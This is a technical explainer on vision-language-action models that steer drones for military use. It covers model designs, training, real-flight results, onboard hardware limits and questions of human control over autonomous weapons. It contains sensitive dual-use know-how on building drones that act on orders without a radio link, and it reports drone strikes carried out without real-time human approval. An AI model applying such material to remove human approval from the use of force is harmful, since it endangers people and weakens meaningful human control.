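# Vision-language-action models for military platforms

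## What is a vision-language-action model?

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is an AI model that takes camera images and an instruction in ordinary language and directly produces commands for a robot's movement. Researchers at Google DeepMind coined the term in 2023, when they trained one to control a mobile robot arm. Other groups have since adapted the approach to drones, and defence companies in Europe and the United States now advertise VLAs for military platforms. VLAs are attractive because soldiers already give each other orders in ordinary language, and a machine that could act on those orders might not need a trained pilot or a programmer.

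Consider the order "go to the ridge and watch the road".

A waypoint autopilot, which most drones carry, cannot take the sentence as input. An operator has to find the ridge on a map, enter coordinates and a height, and set the camera's direction. The autopilot then flies from point to point by satellite navigation, and the camera image does not affect the route. If trees hide the road from that spot, the drone still hovers there. Krishnan and Ting, who compare the drones of 2014 with those of 2026, describe the older machine as a thin client because its decisions came from the operator and a small set of hand-written flight routines. More elaborate mission software adds branches for events its programmers foresaw, which New Atlas likens to a large if-then-else flowchart.

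A terminal-guidance drone can do even less with the order, because it has no setting for watching a road. Terminal guidance is software that steers a drone over the last stretch to a target, usually one a person has chosen. It is most useful in a contested environment, meaning one where the enemy jams or degrades communications and satellite navigation. The pilot flies to the ridge by hand, sees a vehicle on the road and marks it on the screen. The software then keeps that patch of the image in the centre of the view and flies the drone at it, even if the radio link drops.

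A VLA would take the sentence itself, together with the current camera picture, and output a short stretch of movement, such as forward and up towards the high ground on the left of the frame. It would repeat this step with a new picture each time, and turn the drone once the road came into view. *Fly as Instructed* (2026) describes the advantage: users can set a flight task through objects, spatial relations and motion commands, without building a detailed list of waypoints. The drawback is that some decisions an operator would have made with a map before take-off, such as which of two ridges to fly to, depend instead on the model's output in flight.

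According to GovAI's *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*, today's drones cannot consistently carry out missions on complex battlefields without human control.

### Foundation models, VLMs and the strict definition of a VLA

A foundation model is a large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to particular tasks. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024) illustrate the advantage in *π0* with software that recognises birds in photographs. Training a model on many images and captions of all kinds, then adapting it to birds, will probably work better than training it on birds alone. They expect the same for robots, where recordings of any single task are scarce.

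A vision-language model (VLM) is a foundation model that takes images and text as input and outputs text. Given a frame from the drone and the question "where is the road?", it might output "along the foot of the slope, partly behind trees", but this text doesn't move the drone. Developers make most VLAs by training a VLM further on recordings of robots in motion until it outputs movement. *Vision-Language-Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (Sa, Park and colleagues, 2026) represents a VLA as a function π: (o, ℓ, q) → a, where o is the camera images, ℓ is the instruction, q is the robot's own state (such as its joint angles, or its position and heading) and a is the action.

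*Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues, 2025) sets the strictest requirement in common use for how directly a VLA must control the robot. Under its definition, a VLA must take both images and language as inputs, may use other sensors as well, and must produce movement "by directly generating control commands". The definition explicitly excludes models that use vision and language only for planning, and systems whose model only picks from a list of ready-made skills, such as "take off" or "circle the object", which other software then performs. It does not require a VLM inside the system or a single undivided network. A VLA may have an upper part that plans and a lower part that controls movement, provided the lower part outputs control commands.

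*Vision-and-Language Navigation for UAVs* (2026), a survey of language-guided drones, describes VLAs as mapping perception directly to low-level motor commands, but few aerial models go that far. *Vision–Language–Action Models Meet World Models* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a model that outputs a velocity in three dimensions and a rate of turn. *UAV-Flow++* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses target positions and headings a short distance ahead. In both cases an ordinary flight controller still converts the output into rotor speeds, so a literal reading of "motor command" would exclude both. They differ from a waypoint planner because the same model that received the order also receives each new image and sets the next short movement, so both the order and the scene guide the drone until the task ends. For aircraft, "control commands" in the strict definition can therefore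 reasonably include these short movements.

### From RT-2 to drones

Before 2023, engineers who put language models into robots mostly used them as planners. The model broke a command into steps such as "pick" and "place", and separate controllers, which did not benefit from what the language model had learned, carried out each step. In *RT-2*, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) removed this division by training existing vision-language models to output robot movements in the same format as words. They used a mix of web data and demonstrations that 13 robots recorded over 17 months in an office kitchen.

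In about 6,000 trials, the robot followed commands that were not in its demonstrations. With step-by-step reasoning added, RT-2 could pick out a rock as an improvised hammer. The web data let the robot follow more commands, but its physical skills stayed within the range of the demonstrations. Similarly, a drone's model might recognise a type of vehicle it had seen only in web pictures but still fly only the manoeuvres that pilots had shown it.

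RT-2 was also very large, with 55 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) in its biggest version. No computer on the robot could run that version, so the team ran it offboard, on cloud machines that the robot reached over a network, and got one to three commands a second. Onboard computing, where the model runs on the vehicle itself, required a smaller model.

*OpenVLA* (2024) introduced a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 970,000 robot demonstrations. Its success rate across 29 tasks was 16.5 percentage points higher than that of a 55-billion-parameter relative of RT-2, and it ran about six times a second on a single consumer graphics card. The model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download, run and modify its trained parameters. A company or an army can therefore start from a working VLA without paying for the original training.

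π0, from the company Physical Intelligence, is smaller still at 3.3 billion parameters, and Black and colleagues trained it on more than 10,000 hours of robot data. Its main contribution was smoother and faster movement. It produces an action chunk, a short sequence of future movements that comes out in one go (50 steps in their experiments), and can control a robot at up to 50 commands a second. Their showpiece was folding laundry.

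Vision-language-action models for aircraft soon followed. Sa and colleagues single out CognitiveDrone, which was trained on more than 8,000 simulated flights and outputs movement in three directions plus a turn. *AerialVLA* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) maps camera images and deliberately vague directions to continuous flight commands, and includes a landing signal so that the drone needs no separate object detector to determine where to stop. For a study published in November 2026, Yang and colleagues had certified pilots fly 30,692 short manoeuvres over three university campuses, and paired each flight with an instruction such as orbiting a car or hovering beside a landmark. After further training by trial and error in simulation, the model completed 93% of 273 test flights, up from 76%.

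Those test flights took place in simulation. The team also flew a real drone, indoors and outdoors, but the model ran on a ground station and sent commands to the drone over a link. The tasks are also short. Such a model can handle "Fly past the tree on the left", but flying to a ridge a kilometre away and then keeping watch for an hour is a different kind of task.

### Three ways to build a machine that follows spoken orders

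A strict VLA, in which one model handles everything from image to movement, is only one way to get a drone to the ridge. Anything the model picks up from the image can immediately influence the steering, including things no programmer thought to name. This directness is also a weakness, because the model may act on an order without first producing a written plan that a person could read.

In a hierarchy of agents, language models sit above the existing controllers, which are left unchanged. The top layer is an orchestrator, software that splits an order into tasks and assigns them to several machines. For the ridge, it might send one drone to a set of coordinates, point its camera down the slope and hold a second drone in reserve. The American company Scout AI has demonstrated such a system, the Fury Orchestrator, with a ground vehicle and several drones. According to TechSpot, a model with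 more than 100 billion parameters planned the mission and delegated it to onboard models of around 10 billion parameters, which issued commands to the vehicles' drive systems and flight-control software. Flaherty adds in *Swarm control* that the Orchestrator reads each vehicle's documentation and writes instructions in JSON, a structured text format, for the vehicle's existing interface.

Researchers have built simpler versions for single drones. Sa and colleagues report that a language model given a description of a drone's functions can turn "survey the perimeter at 20 m" into waypoint commands with no special training. Letting the model write free-form code is slow, so a system called TypeFly restricts it to a tiny programming language for drones, which cuts the delay to under half a second. The advantage of all these designs is that a commander can read the plan as text and refuse it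 before anything flies.

The most conservative design gives a VLM no authority over movement. Conventional software sends it the camera image, receives a description or the location of "the ridge" and "the road" in the frame, and does the rest with an ordinary path planner. Krishnan and Ting describe this design, in which the VLM finds the object that an operator has named in the video feed. Engineers can then build height limits and no-fly zones into the planner, and those limits hold whatever the VLM outputs. They don't correct a wrong label, so if the VLM marks a farm track as the road, the planner will take the drone to the wrong place.

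Mixtures of these designs are likely to prevail. Sa and colleagues think the most promising approach pairs a slow module that reasons with a fast one that acts. Such a pair can still be a VLA in the strict sense if the fast module has learned to produce control commands from images.

### The loose sense

Defence companies use the term more loosely. When the German company Helsing and the French AI developer Mistral announced a partnership in February 2025, Helsing (2025) said their VLAs would enable "defence platforms to understand their environment, communicate naturally with operators" and support faster decisions. The announcement contains nothing about control commands, and a VLM with a good voice interface would provide most of the promised capabilities. Mistral's *Helsing develops next-generation AI systems for European defense* (2026) repeated the promise fourteen months later in nearly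 the same words. The headline of Sraders's report on the deal, *Helsing and Mistral partner to develop LLMs for defence* (2025), refers to large language models, which produce text.

Scout AI has used the Fury brand for two different systems. Defense One (2025) reported in April that the company had designed its Fury model to "issue real-time motor commands" to robotic vehicles, which makes it a VLA in the strict sense. The later Fury Orchestrator is also called a VLA, but Scout AI's press release describes it as a layer between command systems and unmanned vehicles. As Flaherty describes it, Orchestrator writes instructions that other software executes, so it falls outside Kawaharazuka and colleagues' definition. Strict VLAs may well run at a lower level in the same vehicles, but the published accounts do not make this clear.

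Researchers also use the term "VLA" loosely, so salesmanship is only part of the explanation. UAV-VLA takes satellite pictures and a written request and produces a mission plan with waypoints and altitudes, but it does not steer the aircraft. *Pure Vision-Language-Action (VLA) Models* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) still lists it as a VLA, and Sa and colleagues call it the most complete aerial VLA to date.

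This difference affects how to interpret claims about VLAs. Sa and colleagues also write that nobody has demonstrated a multi-drone VLA on physical hardware, and Scout AI's demonstration contradicts them only if the Orchestrator counts as a VLA. Yang and colleagues measured the 93% on a model that steers, so a buyer can't use it to judge a model that writes plans. It helps to ask a vendor what the model outputs, how often, and which software receives the output.

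### Autonomous weapons and the human in the loop

None of these designs is a weapon in itself. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action, though governments still dispute the exact legal wording. The human role is usually described as in, on or out of the loop. With a human in the loop, each attack needs a person's approval. With a human on the loop, a person watches and can stop the machine. With a human out of the loop, nobody approves the attack or is in a position to stop it.

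People also use these phrases loosely. Flaherty writes that the Fury Orchestrator submits its mission plan for approval and then keeps a human operator "in the loop for supervision", but supervision is usually called being on the loop. TechSpot reports that in Scout AI's test a drone detonated an explosive charge against an unarmed truck without real-time human intervention. Whether approving the plan amounted to approving the attack depends on how specific the plan was. A person chose the target if the plan identified that particular truck, but the machine chose it if the plan only described a type of truck for the drones to find.

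Requiring an operator to approve each attack can also become a formality, because automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can lead the operator to approve every one. This is why there are calls for meaningful human control, the standard that people, and not only machines, must actually govern a use of force.

A VLA doesn't have to be part of a weapon. It can do laundry, and a drone that only watches the road is a sensor. An autonomous weapon doesn't need a VLA either. One kind of munition circles over an area and dives on any radar that switches on, so it selects and engages its target without a camera or language. In September, Amir (2026) reported in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* that a Swedish drone had chosen and bombed a target with the help of a map drawn by humans. If no person confirmed that choice, the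 drone meets the definition of an autonomous weapon, whatever kind of software chose the target.

An armed drone that flies to a ridge under a VLA's control but waits for a person to approve each strike is not an autonomous weapon. It would become one if the order were changed to "go to the ridge and destroy any military truck on the road" and the approval step were removed. The order would then only describe the target, and the model would select it by identifying what counts as a "military truck".

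## How does such a model turn an order and an image into movement?

The hardest step in flying a drone with a VLA is turning the camera image into commands for the flight controller. A model that would normally output words has to output distances in metres and angles in degrees.

### One control cycle

Suppose a drone has just taken off with the order "go to the ridge and watch the road", and its camera captures a frame. A network called the visual encoder divides the frame into small square patches and converts each patch into a token, a list of numbers that describes it. A tokeniser splits the order into words and parts of words and converts these into tokens too. The model also receives the drone's own state. Yang and colleagues write the drone's position and heading as text and attach them to the order. They also give the model two pictures, one from the start of the task and one from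 the present, so that it still has the starting view for reference.

The VLM at the core of the VLA, called the backbone, then processes all these tokens together. Each layer updates the tokens with information from other tokens, so the patches that show high ground can change the numbers that stand for "ridge". After the last layer, some tokens combine information about the order, the scene and the drone's position.

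A smaller network, the action head, converts these numbers into a movement. Sa and colleagues write the whole chain as

a = f_act( f_VLM( f_vis(I), Tok(ℓ), q ) )

Here, I is the camera image, f_vis the visual encoder, Tok(ℓ) the order as tokens, q the drone's state, f_VLM the backbone, f_act the action head and a the resulting action. For a drone, the action usually consists of four numbers, three for moving forwards, sideways and upwards, and one for turning.

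The flight controller turns the model's output into movement. A quadrotor has four rotors but six ways to move (three directions and three rotations), so it has to tilt before it can fly forwards. Conventional control loops work out the tilt and thrust at least 250 times a second, and can correct for a gust long before the model's next output. *OpenFlyV2* (Liu, You and colleagues, 2026) adds another piece of software between the model and the flight controller. This software follows the waypoints that the model outputs and converts them into speeds and turn rates for the controller of a commercial DJI drone.

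Then the camera delivers a new frame and the cycle starts again. The route to the ridge is the sum of these short movements, and no component of a basic VLA calculates the whole of it.

### Movement as tokens

Language models choose each word from a fixed list, and the simplest action head chooses movements the same way. RT-2 and OpenVLA divide each dimension of movement into 256 equal bins and treat each bin as a token.

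If a drone's forward speed can range from −5 to +5 m/s, dividing that range into 256 bins makes each bin about 0.04 m/s wide. A pilot's speed of 1.30 m/s falls into bin 161 (counting from zero), which the software later converts back into the speed at the middle of the bin, 1.31 m/s. The rounding error is at most about 0.02 m/s, or 4 cm over two seconds of flight. That hardly matters for a drone flying to a ridge, though it can matter for a robot whose two arms have to fold a shirt together.

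During training, the head gives every bin a probability. Training reduces a measure of error called the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the bin that matches what the pilot did. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6.

Probabilities also help when pilots acted differently in the same situation. If half of them passed a tree on the left and half on the right, a network that outputs a plain number and minimises its squared error would output the average, which leads into the tree. A head with bins can give both sides a high probability and then pick one.

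The main drawback is that OpenVLA is slow, because it generates tokens one at a time and each needs another pass through a very large model. Ten future positions with four numbers each would take 40 passes. Yang and colleagues avoid this by adding ten placeholder tokens to the input, one for each future position, from which a small head computes all 40 values at once. They also tried a tokeniser called FAST, which compresses a whole sequence of movements into fewer tokens, but the success rate in their simulator fell from 75.6% to 64.1%.

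The action bins cover only the range of movements in the training flights, so the action head cannot command a movement much larger than the pilots made. This limits extreme commands but also rules out an unusually sharp evasive turn.

### Flow matching

π0 brought a different kind of action head to VLAs. Flow matching starts from random numbers and shifts them step by step until they form a movement, so it needs no bins.

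Let A be a recorded stretch of a pilot's flying, written as one long list of numbers, and let ε be a list of the same length filled with random noise. Training mixes the two:

x(s) = (1 − s) · ε + s · A

The number s runs from 0 to 1 and sets the mixture. At s = 0 the list x(s) is pure noise, and at s = 1 it is the pilot's movement. (It has nothing to do with time in flight.) The straight line from the noise to the movement always has the direction A − ε, and the network learns to predict this direction from the mixture. Its loss is

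L(θ) = E ‖ v(x(s), s, c) − (A − ε) ‖²

where v is the direction that the network predicts, θ stands for the network's adjustable parameters, and c is what the backbone has computed from the picture, the order and the drone's state. The double bars measure the length of the error, and E is the average over many recorded movements, random draws of noise and values of s.

In flight there is no recorded movement to aim for. The head draws fresh noise as x(0) and follows the predicted direction in K equal steps:

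x(s + 1/K) = x(s) + (1/K) · v(x(s), s, c)

After K steps, x(1) is the movement that the drone will fly. π0 uses ten steps. In an example with a single number, if the noise is −1 and the pilot's speed was 3 m/s, the direction is 3 − (−1) = 4. A quarter of the way along the path, the mixture is 0, and the remaining three quarters add 3, which gives the pilot's speed. Liu and colleagues reverse s, with noise at 1 and movement at 0, which only changes the signs.

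Using fewer steps saves time but makes the result cruder. In the tree example, pure noise contains no information about which side the drone should pass on, so the prediction with the lowest loss points towards the average of all the recorded movements, and a single full-length step would end at that average. With several small steps, the list can drift towards the left or the right, and later predictions then reinforce that side.

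Liu and colleagues measured the effect in simulation, where their basic model succeeded in 49.8% of flights with one step and 56.4% with two. They wanted to use only one step because their drone's computer was small, so they had the model start from one of four typical flight shapes, adjusted to the situation and with some noise added. In a version with a compact memory of the flight so far, this raised the one-step success rate from 53.5% to 57.1%, and a second step then added less than one percentage point.

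Sa and colleagues consider flow matching the best action head, but most of their evidence comes from two-armed robots, which have to coordinate 16 numbers at every moment. The case is weaker for drones, which have only four. Yang and colleagues trained their own model, which uses bins, and an adapted π0, which uses flow matching, on the same simulated flights. Their model succeeded more often, at 73.1% against 68.9%, but the two also have different backbones, so the comparison doesn't settle which head is better.

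### Action chunks and old pictures

Both kinds of head usually output several commands at once, called an action chunk, so the large model doesn't have to run for each one. In Yang and colleagues' model, a chunk has ten positions, 0.2 seconds apart, and covers two seconds of flight.

The drawback is that the drone acts on an old picture. If it flies a full two-second chunk at 10 m/s, it covers 20 metres before anything new in view can affect its path. A cable that was invisible in the last frame may be within those 20 metres. The picture is already out of date when the chunk begins, because transmission and computing take time.

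Yang and colleagues partly correct for this by measuring the delay between taking the picture and sending the command, then skipping the positions the drone should already have passed. With a delay of 0.4 seconds and five positions a second, they would drop the first two. This prevents the drone from flying back towards a point behind it. It doesn't correct the aim, so if the drone was approaching a car that has since driven off, the remaining positions still lead to where the car was.

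A more thorough remedy is to replace each chunk before the drone has finished it. Some systems blend the overlapping parts of the old and new chunks with a weighted average, but averaging "pass on the left" and "pass on the right" would again steer the drone into the tree. Liu and colleagues instead compute the next chunk while the drone is still flying the current one. They give the model the commands that the drone will carry out in the meantime, and the model learns to continue from there. Their model produces a new chunk of 12 waypoints ten times a second, so the drone never flies most of each chunk.

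### How developers train these models

The VLM starts out with knowledge of what roads and ridges look like, but training on flights can erase some of it. *VLA-AN* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports this loss in OpenVLA and π0 after they were adapted to drones, when both models did badly on orders such as "Find the third tree from near to far". To reduce this risk, developers usually keep mixing questions about pictures into the training data. Liu and colleagues combined about 70,000 simulated flights with 60,000 questions and answers about aerial views.

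The model learns to fly by imitation. It receives the picture and order that a pilot had, and training adjusts it until its output resembles what the pilot did. The pilots in Yang and colleagues' study each had more than 800 hours of experience, and they flew using only the view from the drone's camera. The restricted view matters because a pilot who could also look up at the drone would react to things that the model can't see.

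Models trained by imitation are known to recover poorly from mistakes, because good pilots rarely get into trouble and their recordings contain few examples of recovery. When a model drifts slightly off course, the camera view no longer resembles its training images, so it makes a larger error and drifts further.

A model can practise such situations in simulation. Yang and colleagues had their model attempt each simulated task eight times. A program scored every attempt for the manoeuvre and the final position, and training made the actions from the better attempts more likely, with extra weight on rare successes. The success rate for turning by a given angle rose from 24% to 100%. However, the model practised only four kinds of task, and its performance on the others slipped slightly, so the rise in the overall success rate to 93% came from those four. The test flights took place in the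 same virtual campus as the training flights.

Developers can also train the model on recordings of flights in which a safety pilot took the controls when the model went wrong. Such a recording shows a bad situation that the model itself got into, followed by a skilled recovery, which ordinary demonstrations lack. The developers add it to the training data, train again and repeat. The general method is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, in which an expert supplies the right action for situations that the learner has reached. Lee (2026), in *Aero-VPA*, used it for a small flight model that is an alternative to VLAs. Sa and colleagues likewise note that recoveries from near-failures improve robustness more than their number would suggest. Takeovers need care as training data because the seconds before the pilot reacts show the mistake, which the model shouldn't copy. They also capture only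 the errors that the pilot noticed.

### From robot arms to drones

Most of these methods come from research on robot arms, and Sa and colleagues estimate that drones are about two years behind. Some practices from that research don't carry over well.

Stopping when the model is uncertain is a much weaker safeguard for a drone than for a robot arm. An arm can usually stop, and often the worst result is an unfinished task. Some arm controllers halt automatically when the model's uncertainty passes a threshold. A quadrotor can hover, but this drains the battery and requires a reliable estimate of its position, and it may stop in the path of a vehicle or a swaying branch. A fixed-wing drone can't hover.

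A drone's view also changes faster, because the camera moves and tilts with the aircraft, and an object can leave the frame within a second. *AeroAct* (2026) addresses this by training a model to predict upcoming camera frames along with the movements, so that it learns how each movement changes the view. In flight, the model outputs only the movements. It has flown on a real quadrotor, and in tests, a history of several frames improved how well it tracked and searched for objects.

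Flight data are also scarce. The largest open collection of robot recordings has more than a million episodes from 22 types of robot, while Yang and colleagues' dataset has 30,692 real flights, most of them shorter than 20 metres. Robot arms can collect more data by practising on real objects, because dropping a shirt does no damage. A drone that fails may destroy itself or hurt someone, so it has to practise mostly in simulators, which poorly reproduce gusts and the air currents from the rotors. One partial solution is to have the model output waypoints instead of motor commands. Wu and colleagues argue that it can then learn from recordings of quite different robots, including ones that walk.

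### VLA-AN, a model for flying among obstacles

Wu and colleagues, from Zhejiang University and the company Differential Robotics, designed VLA-AN for small drones that fly in offices, corridors, parks and streets. The model runs on the drone itself and makes two to three decisions a second. Given an order such as "go to the right side of the white chair with clothes on it", it outputs a target point, a heading and a signal that shows whether the drone needs a new goal. It compares the current picture with the first one to check whether the task is complete.

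VLA-AN's training data include more than 100,000 flight paths. For many of the scenes, the team filmed real places and turned the videos into three-dimensional models with Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a cloud of soft coloured blobs and can show it from new angles. In these scenes, people wrote the orders and set the start and end points, and a conventional path planner with the full map produced the routes that VLA-AN learned to imitate.

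Training had three stages. Stage I used questions about pictures, object locations, and logical and scientific problems. Stage II added flights and taught the model to output waypoints and headings. Stage III was reinforcement learning, in which the model produced several answers to each instruction and training favoured the better ones. The rewards covered answers about the scene, object locations, and the format and content of commands. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, rewarded whole simulated flights.

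Wu and colleagues also trained versions without some of the stages. These are their success rates in per cent:

| Stages used | Scene reasoning | Locating objects | Flying to an object | Long routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.4 | 68.2 | 34.2 | 20.4 |
| I | 87.2 | 94.5 | 38.1 | 22.5 |
| II | 75.6 | 64.3 | 95.3 | 74.9 |
| III | 82.6 | 76.1 | 45.4 | 36.3 |
| I and II | 82.3 | 91.1 | 92.9 | 72.2 |
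| I, II and III | 85.5 | 94.6 | 98.1 | 85.7 |

A model can evidently be good at finding a chair in an image but often fail to fly to it. With Stage I training alone, a model scores 94.5% on locating objects but 38.1% on reaching them. Flight training alone has the opposite effect. Combining the two slightly reduces flying skill, but reinforcement learning more than makes up for the loss.

A separate safety module draws a path from the drone to the target point and checks it against a depth image, which gives the distance to every visible surface. If the path would hit something, the module marks points on the obstacle, calculates a push away from them and bends the path until it is clear. It then recalculates the timing so that the drone can fly the new path. This correction is purely geometric, so if the model has chosen the wrong target, the drone will still fly to it.

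Wu and colleagues did not test VLA-AN without this module, so its contribution to the success is unknown. Lee tested a similar safety layer on 180 missions with and without it. With the layer, crashes fell from 72.2% to 22.2% of missions and successes rose from 21.1% to 52.2%. The share of missions that ran out of time also rose, from 2.8% to 23.3%, so avoiding a crash often didn't get the drone to its goal.

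The simulated tests of VLA-AN covered eight kinds of task, including flying to an object, passing through tight spaces, searching for a specific object (such as a voltmeter that reads 48 volts), carrying out spoken-style commands like "turn 45 degrees to the right", and following a person. VLA-AN did better than adapted versions of OpenVLA, π0 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5. It followed people successfully in 82.0% of attempts, although examples of this task made up less than 1% of its training data.

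The model's highest success rate, 98.1%, is for one kind of task, flying to a single described object. A model small enough for a drone can therefore match a description to an object in view and reach it nearly every time, at least in scenes like those it trained on. About one in 53 of these orders fails. Longer orders with several goals fail about one time in seven, roughly what to expect if each of three legs succeeds 95% of the time.

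The figure does not measure success on real missions. Wu and colleagues also flew two real drones and describe the results as comparable to the simulation, but they do not report the number of flights or failures. The tasks also assume that the object is present and that nobody is trying to hide it.

### What happened in real flights

Liu and colleagues provide much better real-world evidence. They made 300 flights with OpenFlyV2 at ten sites, including campuses, factories and parks. The model ran entirely on the drone and had never trained on a real flight. Half the orders named one landmark and half named two, for example a white angular building followed by a left turn towards a beige one. An observer counted a flight as a success if the drone followed the described route and ended with the right landmark near the middle or lower middle of the picture.

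The drone succeeded 160 times, or 53%, with a margin of error of about six percentage points. The results aren't directly comparable with VLA-AN's, because the tasks were different and the orders harder. The success rate was close to the model's results in simulation, 63% in familiar environments and 51% in unfamiliar ones, although the simulation used a different criterion (ending within 25 metres of the goal without a collision). The team kept the altitude constant for safety, so the flights provide little evidence of whether the model can climb over a ridge or descend between trees.

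Yang and colleagues' real flights are harder to interpret. The researchers report individual examples without a success rate. Their own model flew only indoors, around a tree and past a sign, while the outdoor examples came from their adapted version of π0.

In most of OpenFlyV2's 140 failures, the model picked the wrong building or the drone turned too far and left the route. Similar-looking buildings were probably a bigger problem than unfamiliar places. The model succeeded in 46% of flights on the campuses, where the architecture is uniform, and 56% elsewhere, but its success rate was higher at new sites (55%) than at the two that had been part of the training scenes (49%). Liu and colleagues conclude that telling landmarks apart limits the model more than producing the movement does, and suggest that it should verify the landmark before committing to a route. The excessive turns occur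 because each chunk covers only the next short stretch, and the model has no way to detect that small heading errors have added up.

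## Can such a model run on a drone, fast enough for combat?

VLA-AN and OpenFlyV2 both ran on the drone itself, so a small VLA can already fly a drone without a radio link. Larger models can reason better about a scene, but they respond more slowly and need more memory and power than a small drone can carry.

Most research systems run the model on a ground station and control the drone over a link, which adds delay and creates a single point of failure, according to the survey *Vision-Language Navigation for Aerial Robots* (2026). In a war, the enemy will try to jam that link. Daniels (2026), in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, advises the US military to presume that most of its future operations will have poor or no connectivity. Some drones in Ukraine trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming can't affect, but the cable limits where they can fly. A drone needs the model on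 board if it has to keep following its order after the link drops.

### Memory

A computer has to hold a model's parameters in memory while the model runs. The space they take up is

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter / 8

At the usual 16 bits per parameter, a model with 10 billion parameters needs 20 GB of memory and one with 100 billion needs 200 GB. Scout AI's onboard and planning models are roughly these sizes. Quantisation, which rounds the parameters to fewer bits, reduces the memory needed to 5 GB and 50 GB at 4 bits per parameter. In practice the computer needs more than this, because it must also hold the operating system, the camera software and the model's intermediate results.

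The most widely fielded chips for running AI on drones are NVIDIA's Jetsons, according to GovAI. A buying guide for students, NVIDIA's *back to school*, lists the Orin Nano with 8 GB of memory and the AGX Orin with 64 GB. The largest module, the T5000 from the Thor series, has 128 GB. NVIDIA plans to release a 32 GB version, the T3000, in early 2027, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *英伟达推出全新Jetson Thor计算机，搭配智能体技能，大幅压缩机器人内存使用量* (2026). The table shows which models would fit:

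| Jetson module | Memory | 10 billion parameters at 16 bits (20 GB) | 10 billion at 4 bits (5 GB) | 100 billion at 4 bits (50 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orin Nano | 8 GB | No | Barely | No |
| Orin NX | 16 GB | No | Yes | No |
| T3000 | 32 GB | Yes | Yes | No |
| AGX Orin | 64 GB | Yes | Yes | Barely |
| T5000 | 128 GB | Yes | Yes | Yes |

None of them has room for 100 billion parameters at 16 bits.

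Cost is a further limit, especially for drones that an army expects to lose. In July 2026, the Russian site ServerNews reported that NVIDIA had raised its Jetson prices (*NVIDIA повысила цены на модули Jetson*). The bulk price of the basic Jetson Nano rose from $99 to $199. NVIDIA gave no reason, but ServerNews suspects a shortage of memory chips.

### Weight and power

Wu and colleagues ruled out the Thor series for VLA-AN as too heavy. They chose the 16 GB Orin NX, which added about 80 grams to the drone, and ran it in a 30-watt mode. The T5000, a Thor module, draws between 40 and 130 watts, according to NVIDIA.

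Whether a drone can spare that much power depends on its size. Its hover time is

T = B / (P_base + P_comp)

where B is the battery's energy, P_base the power that the motors and electronics draw, and P_comp the power that the AI computer draws. De Curtò, Liz and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Aware Multilingual Vision–Language Models for Drone Smart Sensing*, use this formula with the manufacturer's figures for several DJI drones. The portable Mavic 3 Enterprise has a 77 Wh battery, draws 103 watts and hovers for 45 minutes. A 30-watt computer would cut that to about 35 minutes, and a 130-watt computer to 20. The much larger Matrice 300 draws 598 watts anyway, so even the 130-watt computer would only cut its hover time from 55 minutes to 45. The computer's weight would shorten all these flights further.

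Heat can also slow the computer. Butler, Stewart and colleagues (2026) warn in *Computing on the Fly*, a report on civilian drones, that a processor under thermal stress changes its clock speed, which makes its response time irregular. A model that makes three decisions a second on a cool test bench may therefore make fewer on a hot day.

### The energy and accuracy of small VLMs

De Curtò and colleagues also measured the energy use of five open-weight VLMs with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Each model answered questions in 13 languages about details of 210 street scenes, such as which vehicles were visible and where the hazards were. Phi-3-Vision used the least energy, at 66 Wh per 1,000 queries, and InternVL2 used the most, at 165 Wh.

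Querying a model once every 20 seconds would cut the Matrice 300's flight time by 1.1 to 2.6 minutes, depending on the model. It would cut the Mavic's by 4.7 to 10.1 minutes, or 10% to 22% of its hover time.

Average accuracy scores ranged from 0.125 to 0.160 out of 1. These low scores are poor evidence about what the models can see, because the scoring mostly checked for expected English words. A correct answer in Arabic could get almost no credit, while a model that wrote "car" for a picture without cars could gain some. In English alone, the models scored between 0.44 and 0.57. De Curtò and colleagues found no correlation between energy use and score. They conclude that designers can choose a model that uses less energy without losing accuracy, but the scores are too crude to support that conclusion.

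The energy figures are more reliable, but they come from an H200, a data-centre chip that drew more than 320 watts during the tests. De Curtò and colleagues recommend repeating the measurements on the computer the drone will carry.

Energy use depended almost entirely on how long the model took to answer, which depended on the length of the answer. Phi-3-Vision used 66 Wh per 1,000 queries on average, or about 240 joules for each answer of up to 300 tokens. VLA-AN, at 30 watts and 2.5 decisions a second, uses about 12 joules per decision. The comparison is rough because the hardware differs, but a VLA has a clear advantage because it can output a few movement tokens instead of a paragraph.

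### Speed

VLA-AN makes 2 to 3 decisions a second, so a drone flying at 20 m/s (72 km/h) travels about 7 to 10 metres between decisions. VLA-AN also needs half a second to turn a picture into a command, so the drone can be acting on a picture taken 20 metres back.

Reaching even this speed took a lot of engineering. Wu and colleagues' unoptimised version needed 4.1 seconds per decision, in which time the drone would fly 82 metres. The visual encoder took more than half of that time, partly because the module's graphics processor didn't support some of the encoder's operations and the slower main processor had to do them. After the team rewrote the encoder, its time fell from 2.35 seconds to 0.12.

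Models that reason in words before they act are much slower. On the Orin NX, a compressed 7-billion-parameter version of VLA-AN took 0.11 seconds per token. At that rate, 200 tokens of reasoning would take 22 seconds, in which a drone flying at 20 metres per second would travel 440 metres.

A bigger module helps less than its advertised computing power suggests. To generate one token, a typical language model has to read all its parameters from memory. The T5000 can read 273 GB a second, according to Jetson AI Lab's *Introduction to Jetson*. At 4 bits per parameter, that limits a 100-billion-parameter model to five or six tokens a second and a 10-billion-parameter model to about 55. Some models are faster because they use only part of their parameters for each token, but all the parameters still have to fit in memory.

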